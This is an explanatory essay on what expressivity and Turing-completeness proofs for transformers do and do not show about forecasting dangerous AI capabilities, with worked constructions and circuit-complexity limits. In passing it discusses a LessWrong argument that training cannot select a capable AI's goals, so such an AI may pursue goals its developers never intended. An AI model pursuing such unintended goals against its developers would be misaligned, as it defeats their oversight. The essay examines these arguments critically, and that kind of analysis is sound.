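# What expressivity proofs can and cannot tell us about forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

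## What is an expressivity proof, and why is it read as a warning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An expressivity proof is a theorem about what such a network can compute if its weights can be set to any values. A universality proof shows that networks of some design can represent every function, or carry out every computation, in a very broad class. A limit proof shows that no choice of weights makes a given design compute a given function. People cite both kinds in arguments about how dangerous AI may become, universality proofs as warnings and limit proofs as reassurance. How much the proofs can support those arguments depends on the difference between weights that exist in theory and a system that someone has trained and put to use.

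The expressivity of a network's design, or architecture, is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly defines expressive power as whether a model can represent or solve a given class of functions or problems. For example, the formula y = ax + b is a tiny architecture with two weights, a and b, and each choice of weights gives one straight line. Without any reference to data or training, we can prove that some line passes through any two points with different x values, which is a simple possibility proof, and that no line traces a parabola, which is a simple limit proof.

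Developers set a network's billions of weights by training it, not by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them using examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many steps, the loss is usually low. But because gradient descent uses only the local slope, it can settle on tolerable weights even when far better ones exist.

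Nearly all large language models today are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this architecture layer by layer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the input layer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each later layer, attention adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. In transformers that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the final vector determines the next token. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass, and it has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

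The model appends the new token to the text and runs again. If it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers, those tokens form a chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than transformers without one. The context window is the longest text that a model can take in at once (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example). Theorists usually ignore this limit. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains that fixing a maximum length makes every set of strings finite, so many of the distinctions that the theory is meant to draw disappear.

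Some universality proofs concern functions, while others compare the network with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads the current symbol, and the rules determine what it writes, which internal state it enters and which way the tape moves. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other from a description on its tape, and a system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given unbounded time and memory. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) explain why this seems to matter for AI: if a computer can reason at all, however one defines reasoning, any universal machine can do the same.

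The word "unbounded" obscures how much computation or how large a network is needed, and the important thing is how fast these requirements grow with the length n of the input. For an input of 100 bits, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take some 40,000 years on a machine running a billion billion steps per second. Both rates appear in the theory of networks. Sutherland (2025) states in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation* that a two-layer network can represent any yes-or-no function of a string of bits, but that the width required is exponential. If a program can compute the function within T steps, a network of a size on the order of T² is enough.

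### A lookup table and four questions

The simplest universal device is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with the right answer beside it. A table for 20-bit strings has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rows, and it can represent any yes-or-no function of those strings if the answers are filled in correctly. The same holds for any function on a finite set of inputs. But the answers stored in a table don't help predict the answer for an input that isn't stored.

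The chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, builds its approximating network from narrow bumps, one for each small stretch of the input, and describes the result as in essence a lookup table. Sutherland observes that people seldom exclaim that decision trees (charts of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each branch) "can do anything", although it is "just as true". Her example is a function that takes any text of up to 128,000 bytes and gives the next bit of a very smart person's reply. Some neural network approximates that function, and so does some enormous decision tree. A lookup table for it would need a row for each possible text, and there are 2 to the power 1,024,000 ways to fill 128,000 bytes, a number with over 308,000 digits.

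An expressivity proof shows only that suitable weights exist for a given ability. It leaves open three questions about a working system. The first is whether a feasible training procedure will find those weights, which is called learnability. The second is how much data and computation training will take. The number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy is called the sample complexity. The third is whether the trained system will show the ability when people use it. Getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation.

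The table shows how much the answers can differ. Suitable entries always exist, and finding them is trivial, since one just writes down each example as it arrives. But after 500,000 different 20-bit strings the table still has 548,576 empty rows, and on those it does no better than chance. Regularities in the function don't help, because a table can't use the answer in one row to fill in another. Getting a table to show an ability only requires looking up the row, but with a language model it can be difficult. Lewandowski and colleagues call the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour "programmability". They credit training with improving programmability, since their proof shows that even untrained models are capable of universal computation.

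Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, because training can't find suitable weights if none exist. Even if they do exist, it remains open whether learning will generalize from its examples and whether gradient descent will come close to the best weights. Sutherland answers "Maybe not" to both questions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that much of the literature nonetheless concerns expressivity rather than learnability, with some exceptions.

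### The proofs in arguments about danger

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or helping someone make a biological weapon. A forecast gives a probability that such an ability will arrive, ideally by a stated date and in a form that people can later check. Some forecasts are much easier to check than others, and *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the June 2024 post that opens the LessWrong sequence *General Reasoning in LLMs*, contains examples of both kinds. It gives a 60% probability that the next generation of models, helped by Python and a simple loop, will solve 85% of a set of visual puzzles, and suggests a cap of 10,000 model calls per puzzle. It also gives a 65% probability that the current architecture, with its surrounding tools, will improve until it can do original AI research, but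 admits to having no good way to make that claim precise.

Such discussions mostly mention universality proofs in passing. For example, another LessWrong post, *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would earn high reward in training whatever its ultimate goals were, so training could not select for the goals its developers intend. A background section, which regular readers may skip, mentions a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any algorithm, and adds that language models "are Turing-complete and can implement any algorithms". The main argument relies on a similar picture, in which the space of possible weights contains the most capable agents the network can implement, and training for high reward ends up at one of them.

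A commenter objected to both background claims. The commenter wrote that the approximation theorem covers only functions with a bounded domain, so it proves less than most people think. The objection to the Turing completeness claim was that a transformer has to mark each token's position with a numerical code, and on an endless tape it would run out of distinct codes. The author replied that this was irrelevant because physical computers and humans have no endless tape either, yet humans are generally intelligent. The commenter answered that finite hardware was not the issue, because the codes would run out even with unlimited resources.

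The author has the stronger argument on the practical issue, since no cyberattack needs infinite memory. But the dispute is only about whether a suitable network exists, which settles little. For example, the author replies that one can make a network that approximates any set of inputs and outputs in a single forward pass. That is true, but a lookup table also fits that description. Another reply is that fairly small networks have been observed to become good at the things that matter. This is evidence about training, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever proved a universality theorem. The post also offers a reason to think that gradient descent reaches distant solutions. In studies of "grokking", where a network first memorizes its examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly, the general solution had been building up from the start. The author concedes that it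 is unclear how widely this holds.

The video *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), made by Rational Animations in partnership with the campaign group ControlAI, brought the universal approximation theorem to a larger audience. The narrator says that AI training draws on "fundamental principles of computation", which suggest that a sufficiently large model should be able to do any intellectual task that humans can. According to a LessWrong commenter, the theorem is on screen at that moment. The commenter first called this dishonest, then withdrew the word, but still argued that polynomials and sine waves have the same property and that the theorem has no bearing on how well a learning algorithm generalizes. Another commenter added that the construction can take exponentially many neurons, about as much room as a lookup table. A member of the video's team later accepted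 the criticism as broadly correct and called the use of the theorem an honest mistake, though the script's main author disagreed. The video's case rests mainly on extrapolating progress from GPT-2 onwards, so it loses little without the theorem.

A demonstration on a real model is a different kind of evidence from an expressivity proof. One LessWrong user reported that Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, could operate as a Turing machine. The user gave it only examples of tapes, about 30,000 tokens of them, and the model worked out the rules and continued new tapes correctly for 24 steps, without an error in more than 500 trials. The user said GPT-4 could not do this. A published proof that transformers are Turing complete does not predict this result, because it applies to the architecture, and so to GPT-4 as much as to Opus. One reader nevertheless cited the proof as a reason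 that Opus's success should surprise nobody, and noted that a few lines of ordinary code do the job far more efficiently. The trials are evidence that one trained model can infer exact rules from examples and follow them for 24 steps, which is relevant to learning and elicitation. They don't show what happens on longer runs, and they involve no harmful task.

Written out in full, the warning runs roughly as follows.

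1. For every function in a very broad class, some sufficiently large network of the given architecture computes it, or comes as close as one likes.
2. A dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, amounts to computing some function in that class.
3. Therefore some sufficiently large network, with the right weights, has the dangerous capability.
4. Developers are training larger and larger networks of this architecture.
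5. Therefore one of those networks will acquire the dangerous capability.

Premise 1 is a theorem once its conditions are stated. Premise 2 is plausible for anything that human experts already do at a keyboard, and statement 3 follows. The gap is between statements 3 and 5, where the argument moves from "can represent" to "will acquire". If "lookup table" replaces "network", the first three statements remain true for inputs of limited length, but the conclusion is absurd however large the tables grow. Statement 5 may still be true of neural networks, but supporting it requires evidence about what training finds, what resources it needs, and what the finished system does.

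People do take this step outright. In one LessWrong exchange, a questioner supposed that current methods could produce human-level AI because they are Turing complete. The reply described a learner that generates random Turing machines, tests each on the data and keeps the best so far. It said this learner would eventually find any computable process, but nobody should expect anything from it soon. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is more careful. It cites a proof about transformers with chain of thought and concludes only that we cannot rule out general reasoning as impossible, which goes no further than statement 3.

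Treating a proven limit as reassurance takes a similar step in the other direction. *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners* proves that a transformer of polynomial size cannot perform all the basic operators on inputs of a certain length, and draws the conclusion in its title. The proof settles whether such a transformer exists, but only for the formal model and exact task in the theorem. To conclude that AI systems will not become dangerous, one must also assume that the dangerous capability requires that exact task, at input lengths where the limit applies, and that the systems people use, with their chains of thought and outside tools, are no more powerful than the model in the proof.

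## What do the universality proofs establish?

The most famous universality proofs concern functions of ordinary numbers. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Each unit in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed curve σ to the result. The network then outputs a weighted sum of its m units:

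f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

In a simple version of the theorem, σ is any continuous curve that flattens out at 0 on the far left and at 1 on the far right. For every continuous function g on a closed and bounded region, and every error e greater than zero, some number of units m and some choice of weights bring f(x) within e of g(x) at every point x of the region. Later proofs allow almost any curve, and Sutherland notes that σ only has to be non-polynomial.

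The theorem fixes the function and the error before the network is chosen, so m can depend on both, and the theorem gives no upper limit on m. The region also has to be bounded. With one input, every unit's output levels off as x grows, so the network's output approaches a constant, and no finite network of this kind can follow a sine wave along the entire number line. Continuity is a milder restriction, since a steep ramp can approximate a sudden jump and be wrong only on a strip as narrow as one likes.

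### Counting the units

Sutherland gives a short proof for functions of one input that also yields a count of hidden units. The proof covers any function g on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds M. To approximate g to within e, Sutherland cuts the interval into about M/e pieces, each of width e/M. Each piece has a hidden unit that switches from 0 to 1 at its left edge, with an outgoing weight equal to the change in g since the previous edge. At any point, the weights of the units that have switched on add up to the value of g at the nearest edge to the left. That edge is less than e/M away and g changes at a rate of at most M, so the error is at most M × e/M = e.

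For example, g(x) = x²/2 has a slope of at most 1 on this interval, so ten units are enough to approximate it to within 0.1. At x = 0.37, the network outputs g(0.3) = 0.045, while the true value is about 0.068.

With d inputs, the same method needs a grid of cells instead of a row of pieces, and the number of cells is about (M/e) to the power d. For M = 1, e = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 10 billion cells. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so its grid would have 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. According to Sutherland, no construction that works for every continuous function can avoid this exponential growth. Particular functions can need far fewer units, though, and she doubts that the functions people care about require the enormous weights used in these constructions. The theorem therefore covers both abilities that need a thousand units and abilities that need more units than there are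 atoms in the universe, and it can't be used to tell them apart.

### From functions to computers

A network of the kind above has a fixed number of inputs, whereas a Turing machine accepts inputs of any length. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) removes this limitation by using recurrent networks, in which each unit's value depends on the values of all the units a moment earlier. It proves that finite recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, with a running time proportional to the machine's own. A single network of about 1,000 units is universal.

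A fixed set of units can hold an unlimited tape because the digits of a single number can store it. In the standard encoding, a stack of bits becomes a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The stack 1, 0, 1, read from the top, becomes 0.313. To add a bit, the network divides the number by four and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove one, it multiplies by four and subtracts the leading digit. Two such stacks, for the parts of the tape to the left and right of the head, make a complete tape. The proof assumes exact fractions of any length, but each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has room for only about 26 stored bits.

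### How a transformer imitates a Turing machine

*Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proved the corresponding result for transformers. The proof uses the original two-part design, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates tokens one at a time. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

The network outputs one token for each step of the machine, rather than keeping a copy of the tape. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol under its head and its last move. There are finitely many such combinations, so they can serve as a vocabulary. The decoder uses three layers to produce each new token.

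1. A small feed-forward network applies the machine's rules. From the current state and symbol, it works out the new state, the symbol to write and the direction of the move, coded as +1 for right and −1 for left.
2. Attention locates the head. If the head starts at cell 0, the sum of all its moves so far is the number of the cell it has reached. This layer gives every earlier position equal weight, which produces the average move, or the cell number divided by the number of steps.
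3. Attention retrieves the symbol. The layer compares the new cell number with the cell number at every earlier step, puts all its weight on the most recent match and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. If there is no match, the head has reached a new cell, which is blank.

While the machine is reading its input, the decoder copies the symbols from the encoder instead. The following example of the retrieval leaves out the input phase.

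| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | right (+1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | right (+1) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | left (−1) |
| 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | | |

At step 3 the head is back at cell 1. It was last there at step 1, when the machine wrote a 0, so the head now reads 0.

The construction also shows why the intermediate tokens are necessary. They are the machine's only memory. One forward pass has three decoder layers however long the computation is, and those layers carry out one step of the machine, so a run of a million steps takes a million tokens.

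*Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides on this theorem by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), first states it as "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1" under a heading that labels the statement too informal. The corrected version specifies that the transformer needs a particular kind of attention, position codes and intermediate steps. Position codes matter because attention by itself ignores order. Pérez and colleagues prove that without position codes, a transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input. It gives the same answer for aabb and aaabbb, so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even.

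Three of the proof's assumptions are further from practice. One is exact arithmetic. The code for position i contains the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i², and around the millionth position the values of 1/i for two neighbours differ by only a trillionth. Fixed precision allows only a finite number of distinct codes, and Pérez and colleagues show that their transformers are then not Turing complete. The LessWrong commenter who raised this objection was right about the theorem. But the precision needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a position code needs about 20 bits for a million steps and about 30 for a billion.

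Another assumption is hard attention, which puts all the weight on the best match or splits it equally between ties. Trained transformers use softmax, which always leaves some weight on every position. The last assumption is unlimited context, which is needed because the match the third layer looks for may be at the beginning of the record.

### Which assumptions can go?

Pérez and colleagues build a new transformer for each Turing machine, but people use one language model for many tasks. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore constructs a single finite transformer that can be prompted to compute any computable function. For each function, there is a prompt that makes the transformer compute it on every input. The prompt is a program in a small language with seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, and two conditional jumps.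 The transformer executes the program and logs each step in its chain of thought. It cannot have memorized all the functions, nor can the prompt list all the answers, because there are infinitely many functions and inputs.

Qiu and colleagues present the result as a theoretical basis for prompt engineering, but it fits that practice only loosely. They chose the weights by hand to make an interpreter, still assuming exact arithmetic and hard attention, so the theorem does not apply to any model a company has trained. The prompt also has to contain the whole algorithm, so anyone who could write such a prompt for a cyberattack would already have the attack program and could run it on a laptop.

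The assumption of growing precision turned out to be unnecessary. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) fixed the number of weights and the bits in each, and let only the context window grow. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A limited context window works like a queue because each new token pushes the oldest one out. One layer with one attention head is enough. Attention fetches the oldest symbol in the window, the newest token supplies the machine's state, and a feed-forward network applies the rule.

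Such transformers with a window proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with s cells of tape, provided s is at least the length of the input. The window therefore has to grow with the memory a task needs, not the time it takes. But a queue gives access only to its front, so the transformer may have to cycle through the entire queue to imitate one step of the Turing machine.

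*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes most of that slowdown. It spreads the tape over many queues of increasing size, so that the machine handles the small ones often and the large ones rarely. The slowdown per step falls from s to s^c, and c shrinks as the transformer gets more attention heads. For a machine with one tape, 60 heads in total give c = 0.1. The table compares the resources needed to imitate a machine that takes t steps and uses s cells on an input of length n. The last two columns give the values for a million steps on 1,000 cells, ignoring constant factors.

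| Construction | Bits per number | Context window | Tokens written | Window in the example | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | grows with log t | n + t | t | 1 million | 1 million |
| Qiu and colleagues | grows with log t | t log t | t log t | 20 million | 20 million |
| Li and Wang, one queue | fixed | s | t × s | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Li and Wang, many queues | fixed | s | t × sᶜ | 1,000 | 2 million (c = 0.1) |

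All four constructions use hard attention. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2026) proved that softmax transformers with a chain of thought are Turing complete too, which had been an open question. Their basic model is complete only for restricted inputs, such as strings of a single repeated symbol. To cover arbitrary inputs, they had to add position codes based on the distance between tokens.

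All the proofs require a growing window. Li and Wang call it the minimum that has to grow, since a transformer must at least be able to see its whole input. They also draw the most ambitious conclusion in this literature, that a transformer of constant size has, in principle, enough expressive power for "a form of general reasoning ability". Their reason is that it could run Levin's universal search, a procedure that tries all programs side by side and favours short ones. Levin's method is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor, but that factor roughly doubles with every bit of the program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the factor is around 10³⁰¹.

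### One system or a growing family?

In 2026 the dispute shifted to whether such proofs should be called proofs of Turing completeness at all. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that most of them do not describe a single machine. If longer inputs need a longer window or more precise numbers, each input length has its own transformer. They compare this with electronic circuits. Any computation with a time limit has a circuit for each input length, but nobody calls a single circuit universal. Every proof they place in this category lets the window grow.

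A deployed model has a fixed context window, and software decides what goes into it when the text gets too long. Cui and colleagues call this software the context manager and show that what the whole system can compute depends heavily on it. Suppose the manager replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, as coding assistants such as Claude Code can. The system then has a fixed amount of memory, however long it runs, so it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical or whether an arbitrarily long sum is correct.

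Now suppose the manager keeps the full text in a queue. At each step it shows the model the front of the queue, deletes one token from the front and adds the new token at the back. The same kind of transformer then has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, and a window of two tokens is enough for this. If the transformer can emit two tokens at a time, or read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing complete.

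These results are correct, but the limit on summarizing systems is very high. A window of 256,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10 to the power 1,280,000 different texts. A system with that many possible states is finite in the same sense as a laptop. If a summary loses something important in practice, it is probably because the model summarized badly, not because its memory is finite.

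*Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, the essay by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour that prompted the position paper, disagrees with it about what counts as part of the machine. The essay's first version (2023) argued that transformers are obviously not Turing-complete, because a finite-state machine can simulate them. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this, noting that the attention formula works for a sequence of any length, so a transformer has no built-in maximum window, even if it performs poorly beyond some length. He also regards higher finite precision as an implementation choice, like buying a computer with more memory. Cui and colleagues treat both window and precision as part of the machine, so changing either one makes a different machine.

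Akhlaghpour is critical of the published claims, however. In an essay reviewing sixteen papers, he concludes that five wrongly call their models Turing complete. Eight, with some overlap, present models that are Turing complete but differ from real transformers in critical ways. Three make no claim of Turing completeness but are easily misread as making one. As of October 2024, he held that nobody had shown the standard transformer to be Turing complete.

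Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the transformer. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, and nobody says that adding tape creates a new machine, which favours Akhlaghpour. But a Turing machine's rules stay the same as the tape grows. In Li and Wang's first construction, the position code has to mark the oldest token in the window, so it changes with the window's length, although all the other weights stay fixed. Someone therefore has to decide before the run how much memory the task needs, which supports the stricter definition.

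The latest paper, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on each have a different answer, but in a long enough sum the position codes repeat and tiny attention weights round to zero, so the network can no longer distinguish one sum from the next.

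Qiao and colleagues' result for unlimited precision relies on the fact that, with softmax attention, a single token among n has little influence on the output. They prove that changing one token before the last moves the output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the network cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence on tasks in which one digit changes the answer. They also prove that, if the weights vary continuously and the network may use only a limited number of different chains of thought, training has zero probability of producing a network that handles such a task at every length. They say it remains an open question whether some transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete without these conditions.

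The bound is a weak guide to real systems. For a network with 32 layers and an input of a million tokens, (ln n)³¹/n is about 10²⁹, which rules out nothing. Ignoring the constant, the expression drops below 1 only when the input is longer than roughly 10⁶⁸ tokens.

Qiao and colleagues also define an agent as a loop in which one transformer decides what to do next, another carries it out, and simple tools write the result to a memory. They prove that such agents are Turing complete even if the transformers have fixed precision, because each cycle can imitate one step of a Turing machine. They then compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response, while the agent repeatedly chose an operator, computed that operation and wrote the result back. At 30 operators, the agents led by 23 percentage points with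 Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes only matched the single model or did worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

The experiment is useful evidence that small models make fewer errors when they work in small steps. It does not really test the theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow too large for any fixed network to handle, and an expression with 30 operators fits easily into a single window.

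The dispute matters less for forecasting dangerous capabilities than its intensity suggests, because the systems that raise the most concern already have files, memory and the ability to run code. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing complete regardless of which transformer it contains. They also recommend that theorists add results about resources and learnability.

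### A property that PowerPoint shares

Many systems are Turing-complete by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue by the essayist Gwern Branwen, includes the card game Magic: The Gathering and mov, a processor instruction that only copies data. Programmers have run the video game Doom using mov alone. Microsoft PowerPoint's animations can implement a Turing machine if someone keeps clicking on the only active trigger. CSS, the language that sets the fonts and colours of web pages, and Jira, an office program for tracking tasks, can also implement one. In the strategy game Age of Empires II, players can build logic gates from the way villagers chase goats.

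Turing completeness is common because it requires so little. A system needs memory that can grow and a way to change that memory based on what it already contains. Search-and-replace can be enough, and so can a grid whose cells respond to their neighbours. Langton's ant, which walks over a grid of black and white squares, is Turing complete with only two rules. Branwen concludes that it is hard to write a useful system that is not Turing complete.

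Universality therefore does not distinguish a system that may become dangerous from one that will not. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, cite it against the view that language models merely stitch likely phrases together, arguing that a transformer is "a fully capable, programmable computer". With the right weights and enough context, a transformer is one, but so is a PowerPoint presentation, and nobody concludes from this that PowerPoint can reason. The reason language models are more worrying must be something the two do not share, such as what the models have learned.

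Universality matters in security because attackers who control part of a program's input can sometimes build a hidden computer out of the program's ordinary functions. Branwen's list includes JBIG2, an image compression format. Attackers used a memory bug to chain its operations into a virtual machine, which they used to hack dissidents. The format's universality let them run a program on the target device, but they had to write that program themselves.

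## What do the proofs of limits establish?

A transformer that has to answer immediately gets only one forward pass, so it cannot write out its steps as it does in the Turing machine constructions. The best-known limit proofs concern this case. They show that a certain kind of circuit can compute anything one forward pass can, and theorists have studied the limits of circuits for decades.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

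A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, without loops, that takes n bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, which measures how long the circuit takes if all the gates at the same level work at the same time.

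Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the following classes, circuit size may grow at most polynomially with n, for example as n³.

- AC0 circuits have a constant depth, however large n is. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs.
- TC0 circuits also have a constant depth, but they can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Tying some inputs to 0 or 1 turns a majority gate into a threshold gate, which checks whether at least k of its inputs are 1.
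- NC1 circuits use AND and OR gates with only two inputs each, but their depth can grow in proportion to log n. That is some multiple of 10 levels for a thousand bits and of 20 levels for a million.

Parity, the task of saying whether the number of ones in a string is odd, separates AC0 from TC0. For a string of n bits, a TC0 circuit can use one threshold gate for each k from 1 to n, which outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones. On the string 1011, the gates for k = 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the gate for k = 4 outputs 0, so there are exactly three ones. More gates then check whether that count is odd. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of depth h made of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(h−1))) gates to compute parity, for some positive constant c, so AC0 circuits, which have constant depth, cannot compute it at polynomial size. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat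 in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) lists this among the few strong lower bounds that rely on no conjecture.

Circuits of two-input gates can count ones in logarithmic depth, so NC1 contains everything in TC0. No one knows whether NC1 contains anything more, and several limits on transformers depend on the answer.

### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

The standard argument, which Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, replaces each part of a transformer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. It assumes that the precision of each number is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For an input of a million tokens, this could mean 20 bits.

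1. Most operations involve only a few numbers. Multiplying two 20-bit numbers is a function of 40 bits, so a table with 2⁴⁰ rows covers every case. That is a huge table, but it has only about n² rows, which counts as polynomial, and AND and OR gates can look up a row in constant depth. The same method covers the exponentials in softmax.
2. Attention also has to add up n numbers, one from each position. A table for that would need 2 to the power 20n rows. Threshold gates avoid the table by counting the ones in each binary column and then combining the counts, which takes constant depth.
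3. Softmax then divides by a total. The total of n short numbers is itself short, with about 20 extra bits in this example, so a table works again.
4. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the depth of the whole circuit is that number times a constant.

The upper limit on what a model can compute depends on the assumptions about attention and precision. In the table, "single hard attention" puts all the weight on one position, and "averaging attention" means either softmax attention or hard attention that splits its weight between tied positions.

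| Attention | Bits per number | Ceiling on one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single hard attention | unlimited | AC0 |
| Averaging attention | constant | AC0 |
| Averaging attention | proportional to log n | TC0 |

Single hard attention never averages many numbers, so it doesn't need threshold gates. With a constant number of bits, a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, because each weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the last two ceilings as essentially tight, because such transformers can compute everything in AC0 and TC0 respectively if their vectors may grow polynomially with n. The argument fails with exact real numbers, and transformers may then be much more powerful.

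TC0 is a more informative upper bound than AC0 at the input lengths people use, even though real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, which taken literally would make AC0 the right bound. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can count exactly to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, far more than the 256,000 tokens in a typical long context window. Under the TC0 model, transformers can express parity, so when trained transformers fail at it, the cause must be something other than expressivity, such as training.

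### Five cups and a long list of swaps

A shell game is an example of a problem that may be outside TC0. Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list swaps the cups at two positions.

| Step | Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | D E C B A |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | D B C E A |

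Parity depends only on the number of ones, but the result of a series of swaps also depends on their order. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give C A B.

The swaps can still be worked out faster than one at a time. Steps 1 and 2 combine into one shuffle that moves the cup at position 2 to position 1, the cup at 5 to position 2, and the cup at 1 to position 5. While one worker combines those steps, a second can combine steps 3 and 4, and then one more combination gives the final row. Four steps take two rounds, a thousand take 10, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with log n, and each round needs only a small circuit, so the problem is in NC1.

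David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five cups is also one of the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that if TC0 circuits could do it, they could do everything in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer that meets the assumptions above can track five cups through lists of every length in a single forward pass. Four cups don't pose this difficulty, because one can break shuffles of four objects into stages in which order doesn't matter. Counting is then enough, and threshold gates are good at that. Group theory shows that shuffles of five objects can't be broken up this way.

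Graph reachability is a similar case. The task is to decide whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. The first round of work finds all trips of at most two streets, the second finds all trips of at most four, and so on, so a map of a thousand junctions takes 10 rounds. Reachability is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, so a single forward pass cannot solve it if TC0 differs from NL. This is a weaker assumption than TC0 differing from NC1, because NL contains NC1.

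These limits apply when inputs grow without bound while the network stays the same. They may matter little at realistic lengths, because the number of rounds needed to combine the shuffles grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If a transformer needed two layers per round, 60 layers would be enough for 30 rounds, or about a billion swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a network that tracks every list that fits into its context window. Experiments would have to show whether trained models come close to this.

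### What written steps add

A model can easily track the cups if it can write down the new row after each swap. There are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rows, so a single token can represent a row, and each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the latest row. Tracking a thousand swaps this way takes a thousand tokens.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out in general how much different amounts of writing add to what a transformer can compute. Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) is the main source for the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta report on this question. The results assume precision proportional to log n, and those for linear and polynomial amounts of writing also assume averaging hard attention.

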